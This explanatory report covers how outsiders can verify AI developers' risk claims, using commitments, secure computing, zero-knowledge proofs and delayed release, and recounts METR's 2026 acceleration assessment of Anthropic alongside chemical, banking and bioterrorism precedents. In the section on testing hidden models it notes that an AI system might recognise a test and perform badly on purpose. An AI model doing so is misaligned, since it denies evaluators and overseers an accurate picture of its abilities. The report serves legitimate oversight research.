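
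Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is too early for reviewers to "verify" developers' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field needs more public evidence. Outside scientists will have to trust that reviewers aren't lying, Cotra says, but they should not have to trust reviewers' judgment on hard scientific questions.

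Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the reviewers. If two organisations review the same company and both report only that its risk is "low", nobody can tell which was thorough, and a developer could quietly prefer the friendlier one. Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in as a fairly good example of openness, but acknowledges that METR did not publish its prompts or code. Limited staff time and the need to protect trade secrets will leave similar gaps in most reviews.

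### Committing to a risk model in advance

Readers of a review have to trust the reviewer, but cryptography can replace some of that trust with checks anyone can run. The simplest is a hash commitment, which fixes a document's contents before anyone is allowed to read it.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, whatever the file's length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A developer could therefore finish its risk model, publish the hash, and keep the file private. If it releases the file two years later, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

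If the developer in the invented example commits only to its redacted probability of 0.4, a reader can discover the number by hashing 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 and checking which hash matches the published one. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the number before hashing it, and reveals that string only when it opens the commitment. It could commit to each input separately in this way, then open the number of attempts for critics while keeping the second probability hidden.

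A match proves that the developer has not altered the file since publishing its hash. It does not prove that 0.4 was a good estimate, or even that the developer believed it. A dishonest developer could also publish hashes for ten different risk models and later reveal whichever looked most accurate in hindsight. Readers should insist on a single commitment, labelled with its purpose. They also need a deadline for revealing the file and a second copy held by someone else, because a developer can refuse to reveal a file that would embarrass it.

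Cryptographic commitments would fit California's SB 53 well, because the law leaves the unredacted text with the developer. If a developer published a hash of that text along with the redacted version, investigators could later confirm that the developer had given them the original text.

Researchers and developers have already used this idea to support claims about AI capabilities. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems in an experiment called First Proof and published encrypted answers, which they decrypted about a week later. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it published hashes of the details of software flaws the system had found and promised to reveal the details after repairs. The second case resembles that of a risk model, because immediate disclosure would have helped attackers and a claim without evidence would have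 been hard to believe. However, a probability of 0.4 is harder to check after it is revealed than a software flaw.

### Releasing old models later

A developer could also promise to release an AI system itself after a fixed time, so that outsiders can repeat the tests behind an old risk estimate. Outsiders might find abilities that the developer missed. If the developer knows that they will be able to check its tests in eighteen months, it has a reason to run them carefully now.

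OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2, the text generator it withheld in February 2019. It released larger and larger versions, then the full system that November. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best system of the previous year. Weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the system. Researchers could use these releases to check a risk estimate, though that was not either company's main purpose.

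Repeating the tests would confirm or undermine the developer's claims about what the system can do. It would not show how well the developer's monitoring worked at the time, or how many groups wanted to misuse the system. Outsiders would need a hash of the system's weights from the time of the estimate to confirm they are testing the same system, since the developer could otherwise release a less dangerous version.

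The larger objection is that a release cannot be undone. An AI system that could help with a biological attack in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, and people who download it can remove its safeguards. Keeping such a system's weights private and letting researchers test it on the developer's computers would be safer. Redactions of commercially sensitive details could have expiry dates, because a training method that would help rivals today may be common knowledge in two years, leaving no commercial reason to hide it.

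### Testing a hidden model

Outsiders can learn a good deal about an AI system without having its weights. They write their own questions or tasks, have the developer's computers run them, and see the results. This is the usual way to test commercial systems from outside, and reviewers have used it for years.

Outsiders' tests of an AI system give better evidence than the developer's own tests in one important respect, because the developer did not choose the questions. Outsiders' results can prove that the system has an ability but not that it lacks one, since a cleverer question might have brought the ability out, or the system might have recognised the test and performed badly on purpose.

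Testers also have to trust that the system behind the interface is the one the company uses. They may be testing an older version or one with extra filters. The developer can also read their questions. This is awkward if the questions contain hazardous biology or if the developer might train future systems to answer them.

### Secure computing environments

Some chips can solve part of that problem by sealing off a region of memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a statement containing a hash of the program running inside, which outsiders can check against a program that both parties have inspected. The developer sends in the encrypted weights of its AI system and the reviewer sends in encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's material. Only the agreed result comes out, such as a score of 62%.

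If the hardware works as promised, the result proves that this program ran this AI system on these questions and got this score. The reviewer still needs a hash of the weights to know which AI system that was. The procedure does not show that the questions were good or that a score of 62% means the system is safe.

The hardware does not always work as promised. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a computer extract secret keys from chips of this kind using equipment that costs less than $1,000. This attack is a particular worry here because the developer normally owns the computer. A reviewer might therefore want the computer kept in a building that neither side controls.

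This approach has reached the prototype stage. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) ran standard safety benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside a sealed environment of this sort. This showed that the method is feasible, but Llama 3.1's weights are public, so Meta had no secret to protect. A harder test would run a reviewer's most dangerous questions on a developer's most valuable system.

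### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment because it convinces other people that a statement about hidden data is true without showing them the data. A developer could use one to prove that its secret inputs produce its published total.

The invented risk model is simple enough to show how. Its inputs with AI help are 2 attempts and probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.02. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

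0.301 − 0.301 − 0.398 − 1.301 = −1.699, which is the logarithm of 0.02

The developer now commits to each logarithm using a different kind of commitment from a hash. It scales the logarithm to a whole number x, picks a random number r, and publishes

C = g^x × h^r

where g and h are fixed public numbers and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a huge prime. Nobody can recover x from C, because a different r would make any other x fit equally well. But when readers multiply the four published values of C together, the exponents add up, and the result is a commitment to the sum of the four logarithms. The developer reveals only that sum and the sum of the four random numbers. Readers check that they fit, and they know that the hidden inputs multiply to 0.02 without having learned any of them.

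That check would also accept hidden values of 4 and 0.005, which multiply to 0.02 even though a probability cannot be 4. A complete proof must also show that each hidden value lies between 0 and 1, which cryptographers know how to do. The developer could use similar techniques to keep even the total secret and prove only that it falls below a limit. Readers then could not use a precise total to work out a redacted input.

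Suppose the limit is 0.015 successes a year. The honest developer's total is 0.02, so it cannot produce a valid proof that it is under the limit. A dishonest developer can enter 0.25 instead of 0.4 for the second step, which lowers the total to 0.0125 and allows a valid proof without reducing the risk. The proof guarantees only that the developer calculated correctly from the numbers it chose.

Proofs can also cover an AI system's runs, so a developer could show that a secret system achieved a published test score. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) demonstrated this for several kinds of machine-learning system. But the proofs take a long time to compute. A method published the same year, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At that speed, a test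 of 1,000 questions with one run each would take more than ten days, and an AI agent working on one long task needs many runs.

Proving a risk model's arithmetic takes little computation, since the model involves only a few multiplications, but people seldom disagree about the arithmetic. In the case of Anthropic's flawed staff survey, a zero-knowledge proof could have certified the tally of the sixteen recorded answers without revealing any of them. However, it would have certified the miscounted reply along with the rest, and it would not have exposed the badly designed questions.

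## The 2026 estimate of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI systems about twice as fast as before. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate measures the speed of research, not the probability of catastrophe, but both organisations use it when assessing that risk because faster progress leaves less time to test each new system and build safeguards for it.

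One of METR's objections in May to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* was that the company's argument missed the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before it could take research over completely.

### What Anthropic wrote in August

Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* on 14 August. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", though with noticeably less conviction than before, according to a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning its systems scored too close to full marks for the tests to measure further improvement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production software.

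In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less sure in the private version of the report, which METR also read. Brinsa (2026) compares the two statements in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In private, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

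The two versions are technically consistent, since a company whose best guess is just under 2, and which suspects that guess is too high, believes the true figure is probably below 2. But the public sentence stated this as a fact and omitted how close the estimate was to 2. Someone who read only that sentence could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3.

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is hard to dispute. The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind, and it is difficult to see how a rival could have used the words "roughly two".

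### Why a factor of two mattered

The number comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for how its precautions should keep up with its systems. The version in force since July 2026 contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks it into two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

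This wording leaves a lot to judgment. The fastest sustained rate is a harder standard than the average rate. If Anthropic had once kept up a pace 10% above its average, progress at 1.9 times the average would be only 1.7 times that earlier pace. But the words "or expect" allow the company to meet the threshold based on a forecast, before anyone has measured a doubling.

On 5 November METR published two documents, one of which reviewed the August report's section on automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's systems as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Both can be true because the threshold is what METR calls an "early warning" threshold. Fast research is an early step on a threat pathway, so the July systems could be too weak to cause a catastrophe even if they were helping to build stronger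 ones at double the old speed.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

The other document was METR's own assessment of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

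The data covered systems that Anthropic had not released. METR placed these on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date when each became available to most employees. This matters because a system can help build its successor for months while outsiders still judge the company by its previous release. METR did not ask to try the unreleased systems itself, so it took their scores from Anthropic's records.

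Anthropic gave more access than METR had expected but could refuse individual requests. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check would have given some idea of whether safety research was getting a large enough share of resources to keep up with the faster pace.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

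### An estimate of 1.9, or somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The last column below uses each ratio of the new rate to the old to show how long a year of current progress would have taken at the old rate.

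| Analysis | New rate divided by old rate | Months of old progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Other developers' systems included | 1.4 | 17 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each system's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of systems or the method of turning test results into a scale. Changing that method, particularly the assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, gives the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9.

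If a new system solves ten tasks that the previous one failed, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder those tasks were than the ones the old system could do. The test results don't show this, so somebody has to make an assumption, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The data on this index therefore do not rule out an acceleration of only 10%.

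METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its systems to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warned that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that Anthropic's progress might have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase.

Most of the team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its systems on well-specified tasks at around twice the old rate, though they would not have been surprised if the truth were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They based this judgment on the redacted evidence as well as the index, so readers could not reproduce it even by rerunning every calculation in the table.

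A "well-specified" task has a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. Much research is not like that, since a scientist with a clean result from one experiment still has to decide what to try next. The restriction to well-specified tasks is easily lost in retelling. For example, the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits it and describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

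### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The second condition of Anthropic's threshold concerns the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

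The interviews gave mixed evidence. One researcher said AI let staff try far more ideas, including experiments that nobody would previously have spent a day or two setting up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

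AI explains a large share of the acceleration now but much less of it a year ago, even though the pace has stayed at roughly double since October 2025. Cotra's argument suggests this is because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a laboratory has to do more and more work just to hold its new pace. If it keeps hiring at the old rate, the extra work has to come from AI, even if something else started the acceleration.

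The 80% figure also helps explain how Anthropic's August statement and METR's estimate could both be true. If progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, to use a round figure, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI has added 0.8 to the old rate of 1 and other factors have added 0.2. Without AI the rate would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. AI would therefore be making research less than twice as fast as it would otherwise be today, even though the overall rate has doubled.

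Anthropic's threshold mixes these two questions. It requires a doubling relative to the past, but only that AI automation be a plausible cause. A strict reader of the second condition could object that AI alone had brought the rate only to 1.8. Cotra reads it more loosely and concludes from METR's published findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her reading seems more natural given the word "plausibly", though her conclusion holds only if the doubling is real.

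### What Anthropic removed

METR's findings depended on redacted information, and METR had the right to say so. In the notice at the top of the assessment, METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could publish the results from the capabilities index, including those for unreleased systems, and describe interviews and staff polls. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods), details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR said that the table and notes in the text together covered every redaction that was important for its conclusions.

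The missing evidence bears on the most consequential findings. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have little basis for judging that claim without knowing which potential bottlenecks were examined, and Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks. The public version also gives no breakdown of the acceleration by stage of training, which might have shown whether AI was speeding up the parts that matter most.

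Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." As with its earlier redactions, the commercial and safety reasons are hard to separate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and commented that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

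Readers who can't see the redacted evidence are relying on METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. One trustworthy reviewer is enough to establish what a document contains, but when experts could interpret it differently, redaction also deprives the public of other experts' interpretations.

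Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but preferred this report to none. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and might have shown it much less if obliged to publish whatever METR saw. That is a good reason for METR to have accepted the terms, but Anthropic may not have needed to redact so much.

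### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. In the first week of November, it told investors in its S-1, the filing US law requires before such a sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's two documents appeared, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold.

The company added that it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current systems. The policy permits that, since expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold. But forecasts were among the evidence that Anthropic had removed from METR's assessment, so the public learned that the company had crossed its threshold but did not see the predictions it relied on. The statement also did not settle whether METR was right about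 July, because Anthropic could accept that it now expected dramatic acceleration without conceding that it should have said so in August.

### The British committee's request

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI on 30 September and questioned senior staff from Anthropic and three other developers in October. On 27 November, its chair wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), the committee asked for the full text by 4 December and the basis for each redaction. It was willing to receive the missing material in another form. Anthropic already had the full text, which METR had delivered on 22 October.

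On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to provide either the unredacted report or the missing material. Its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious, but that the omitted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The company called this a trade-off that it continued to assess.

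The reply gave one general reason for all the cuts, although the committee had asked about each. Earlier that year, Anthropic had labeled every redaction separately in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. That report had only five redactions, but listing reasons by type of evidence would have taken little work and shown whether the argument about rivals applied equally to, for example, a training method and a forecast.

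White also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. That proposal is in tension with the refusal, because officials would have to measure the speed to enforce a limit, and they would probably need the kind of evidence that Anthropic was declining to show Parliament.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of a publication, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee responsible for scrutinising AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

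Byrne has the stronger argument. White's stated reason is that the information might help other developers go faster, but a committee of MPs does not train AI systems. White did not mention the risk of a leak, which would be a fair concern because rivals would want to read the document. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a technical adviser read the text on its premises and brief the MPs. The government's AI Security Institute, whose partnership with Anthropic White praised in the same letter, already has people who could do this. The MPs would need such help anyway if METR's specialists found much of the evidence ambiguous.

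As of 5 December, Anthropic had not publicly answered the second request. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the company, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested.

### What outsiders could check

Readers can test part of the estimate against the systems Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz observes that these alone are compatible with a less alarming story, in which capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old pace. The unreleased systems make that story much harder to defend. Adding the recent unreleased systems raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier release, to about 1.9. The data points that best distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump therefore come from systems that outsiders cannot run and that METR had not run either.

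Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text, took another approach and checked whether the published numbers fit together. Effective compute grows through both better methods and more hardware. If each used to supply half of the growth, and the total growth rate doubles while hardware contributes the same amount as before, the contribution from methods has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, three times its old rate. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.

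Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. In a simple economic formula that gives the two equal weight, output rises with the square root of the work when computing power is fixed. Doubling the output then takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra adjusts upward because new ideas get harder to find, and very tentatively estimates about ten times the work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal system made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

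The agreement is striking but provides weak support. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in May it had cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The calculation also depends heavily on its starting assumption. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the contribution from methods rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a factor of 1.8, which requires only about three times as much work before allowing for harder ideas. The staff's figure of 12 would then look considerably exaggerated. An outsider can use this calculation to show that an acceleration of 2 is compatible with the polls, but not that it happened.

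METR was the only party outside Anthropic that could compare the estimates of algorithmic progress with the competing explanations, or examine the bottlenecks and forecasts. It was also the only one that could compare the private August report with the public one. Without that comparison, nobody outside the company would have known that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant an estimate just below 2.

The assessment changed the views of some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz found their surprise puzzling because Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in September. The most likely explanation is that people gave a similar claim more weight when it came from an organisation with no shares to sell. It is less clear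 whether METR also changed Anthropic's view. The company moved from "may imminently meet" to "met" within days of METR's review but has not said that the review was the reason.

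## Chemical plants, bank stress tests and bioterrorism assessments

Long before METR assessed Anthropic, US agencies were publishing conclusions about serious risks while withholding part of the analysis. For chemical plants, the government published the method for working out a worst-case accident but restricted access to the results. It published the results of bank stress tests but withheld much of the method until 2025. For bioterrorism assessments, it kept most of the methods and results secret.

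### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

A US plant that stores large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. The plan includes an off-site consequence analysis, which estimates how far a release could travel and how many people live within that distance. EPA's public rules set the main assumptions. For a worst-case release of toxic gas, for example, the plant must assume that its largest container empties in ten minutes, with too little wind to disperse the cloud quickly. The analysis estimates how much harm a release could do but not how likely it is, so it is only part of a risk model.

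EPA meant to put the plans on the internet, but security agencies objected that terrorists could search them for targets. In August 1999, Congress restricted access to the worst-case analyses. The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* also ordered the government to assess the danger and benefit of disclosure before it wrote permanent rules.

The Justice Department assessed the risk of an attack and concluded that posting the analyses online would increase it, because anyone in the world could compare plants and pick out those that threatened the most people. EPA assessed the effect on accidents and concluded that disclosure would probably make them significantly rarer and less severe. Both conclusions can be true, but the government had no common unit for comparing the added risk of attack with the reduction in accidents.

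Its compromise was to ration access. The government set up 55 reading rooms in federal buildings around the country, according to EPA. Visitors may read the analyses for up to ten sites but may not photocopy or remove them, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules*. The limit is monthly, and people can also look up plants that threaten the area where they live or work. The programme covers about 12,000 plants, so one person copying by hand would need a century to build a national list of targets. A hundred volunteers could do it in a year, but they would have to show identification and sign in at each visit.

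Despite the restrictions, emergency planners can use the full data, and the law gives access to qualified researchers, including those from public interest groups, if they do not pass the data on. A plant may also publish its own analysis.

EPA has changed its policy on less sensitive information several times. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it took even the unrestricted parts of the plans off its website. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, issued in January 2017, would have made plants give basic information about their chemical hazards to anyone who asked. EPA's revised *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) dropped that duty, partly for security reasons. In 2024 the agency restored it for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, and a year later, under a new administration, it announced that it would reconsider.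 The reading rooms remained through all these changes, and when EPA asked in late 2025 to renew the paperwork behind them, it proposed to continue the existing rules.

The evidence that publication makes plants safer is indirect. Since the late 1980s many plants have had to publish how much toxic pollution they release each year, and the reported amounts fell by nearly half in the following decade. Embarrassment probably contributed, but other environmental rules also became stricter in those years. There is even less evidence that the reading rooms improve security. Nobody can count any attacks they prevented, and a terrorist can still find a large chlorine tank on a map.

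### How the bank stress test works

Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how large banks would fare in a hypothetical severe recession. It feeds the recession scenario and detailed data on each bank's loans and investments into 21 component models, which project the bank's revenue and losses over nine quarters. The main output is the bank's capital ratio, roughly its shareholders' money as a share of its risk-weighted assets. The further this ratio falls in the test, the more capital the bank must hold, so a harsh result can cost shareholders a lot of money.

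The Federal Reserve has long published its stress test scenario and each bank's results. From 2019 it also described the general structure of its models and listed their key variables. But it withheld the full equations and their coefficients, which determine how much a rise in unemployment adds to losses on, say, credit cards. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes this as partial disclosure.

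Banks could appeal their stress test results, and Goldman Sachs won a small reduction in its capital requirement in 2024. The Federal Reserve cites that case as an example of useful feedback on one of its models. However, the Federal Reserve checked the full equations through its own validation process.

### How a bank could game a published model

Secrecy made it harder for banks to choose their investments to suit the test. As an invented example, suppose a bank knows that the model projects a 4% loss in a recession on both type A and type B loans. Type B pays more interest, but the bank's own records show that its loss would be nearer 8%. If the bank has $100 billion in type A and moves $30 billion of it to type B, its projected loss stays at $4 billion while its real loss in a recession rises to $5.2 billion. The bank earns more and takes more risk without needing extra capital.

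A bank that doesn't know the model may still find this by chance when it compares its results from year to year, but it would have to guess which change in its portfolio caused each change in the results. With the equations, it can test thousands of hypothetical portfolios in an afternoon.

If large banks all tend to buy assets whose risk the model underrates, a recession that hits those assets will hurt all of them at once. The Federal Reserve calls this danger a "model monoculture". It also expects that banks may put less effort into measuring risk themselves once they can calculate the official result.

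Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, two economists whom the Federal Reserve cites, showed in a theoretical model that hiding the test deters gaming but can also deter lending that would benefit society, because a cautious bank avoids anything that might fail the test. Whether secrecy is worth it in their model depends on how much the regulator knows about the banks and how much harm a failed test does.

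### The lawsuit and the disclosure of the models

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would propose publishing its stress test models for comment. Banking groups sued anyway that month. They argued that the models and scenarios in effect set binding capital requirements, and that an agency must normally let the public comment before it imposes binding rules. They also complained that opaque models made the results volatile (Hintze, 2026).

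With its October 2025 proposal, the central bank published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, their assumptions and limitations, and its reasons for preferring them to alternatives. It still did not publish the results of its internal validation, though it asked whether it should. Those results would show the weaknesses its own staff had found, which would be very useful to critics but also to banks looking for something to exploit.

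Board members disagreed about what outsiders would do with the models. Miran (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that the test had never faced the rigorous scrutiny that disclosure would bring. Michelle Bowman, the head of supervision, was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to make the board act (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Michael Barr, who had previously held Bowman's job, cast the only dissenting vote.

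Barr (2025), in a statement with the same title, predicted that banks would shift into assets whose risks the models underestimated and temporarily buy protection that they could not keep in a real crisis. Barr also expected banks to object in their comments to every assumption that raised their requirements and keep quiet about those that were too lenient. The proposed models for credit, market and operational risk were already more lenient, and by Barr's figures they would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The central bank expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on estimates from the banking industry.

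Barr's best point was that the board published the models while it was still asking whether it should, so it could not have taken them back if the comments had persuaded it not to publish. In the proposal, the board also conceded that disclosure could encourage gaming but did not estimate by how much. It therefore concluded that the benefits justified the drawbacks without a figure for one of the main drawbacks.

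On 30 September 2026 the board voted 6-1 for final rules that let the public comment on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr dissented again. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that the board will average each bank's two latest results from 2028, and that the board expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. In December the banking groups decided to withdraw their lawsuit, as the Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026).

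### Whether banks respond to the test

Some banks probably gamed the stress tests even while the models were partly secret. One study cited by the Federal Reserve, by Marcia Cornett and colleagues, found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter when the test began, then let them fall back. Another, by Falk Bräuning and José Fillat, found that large banks' portfolios had grown more similar under stress testing.

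A more worrying precedent is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large mortgage companies that the US government rescued in 2008. Their regulator wrote its model into a public rule and then failed to update it as the mortgage market changed. The test kept showing that the companies had enough capital until shortly before they collapsed. The Federal Reserve cites this case as a warning about outdated models. A model is more likely to become outdated if the regulator can change it only through a long public process, though publication alone did not cause this failure.

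It is too early to tell what effect the new disclosure has had. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that in the June 2026 test, eight months after the models came out, the banks' total capital fell less than in any year since 2020. The banks then paid record sums to shareholders. One would expect this if banks had learned to game the models, but also if healthy banks had faced an easy test, and Barr had called the scenario proposed for 2026 mild by past standards.

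The central bank found one good way to limit gaming, which is to release the proposed scenario only after taking its snapshot of each bank's balance sheet. To do this, it is moving the snapshot date from 31 December to 30 September. Banks can still criticize the scenario but can no longer rearrange their investments to suit it. The drawback is that the data are three months older. This timing doesn't prevent gaming of the models, because they change little from one year to the next.

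### The bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which compared the risks from 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, which branches at each step of an attack, such as which agent the terrorists choose, whether they manage to produce it, and whether the authorities stop them. Experts supplied many of the probabilities. The assessment is the closest example here to an AI risk model. DHS classified much of it because it effectively ranked ways to attack the country.

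DHS had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the work. Reviewers with security clearances could examine material that the public could not, and they published their conclusions in the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). They found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had "corrupted results", needlessly complicated probability models, and far more detail than the data could support.

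Outsiders might have suspected the last two problems from a general description, because nobody has much data on bioterrorism. But they could not have found the mathematical mistake without seeing the mathematics. Nothing else would have revealed it, because large bioterrorist attacks are so rare that a wrong estimate could go unnoticed for decades. A badly wrong bank model, by contrast, eventually produces visibly wrong forecasts.

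The reviewers also questioned how DHS modelled terrorists, who can watch what defenders do and change their plans. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts think there is a 70% chance that an attacker would choose agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 30% chance of agent B, which would kill 800. The expected toll of an attack is 940. A new vaccine then cuts agent A's toll to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 310, and the vaccine appears to remove two-thirds of the risk. But an attacker who hears about the vaccine will switch to B and kill 800, so the toll falls by only about 15%. A critic who knew only the structure of the event tree could have raised this objection, which strengthens the case for publishing a model's structure even when its inputs must stay secret.

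Another criticism was that DHS normalised its results, expressing the risk from each agent only relative to the others. Even officials with access to the results could therefore tell which agents to worry about most, but not how large the total risk was, so they couldn't judge how much to spend. If agent A accounted for half of the total risk, for example, that total could be ten expected deaths a year or ten thousand.

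DHS disputed much of this in its technical response. It objected that some recommendations went well beyond a review of methods and that many had barely changed since the committee's interim report. The attachments include a paper on "alleged" mathematical errors and a May 2008 letter contesting a key recommendation behind the committee's view that the government should discard the 2006 assessment. Publicly, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions.

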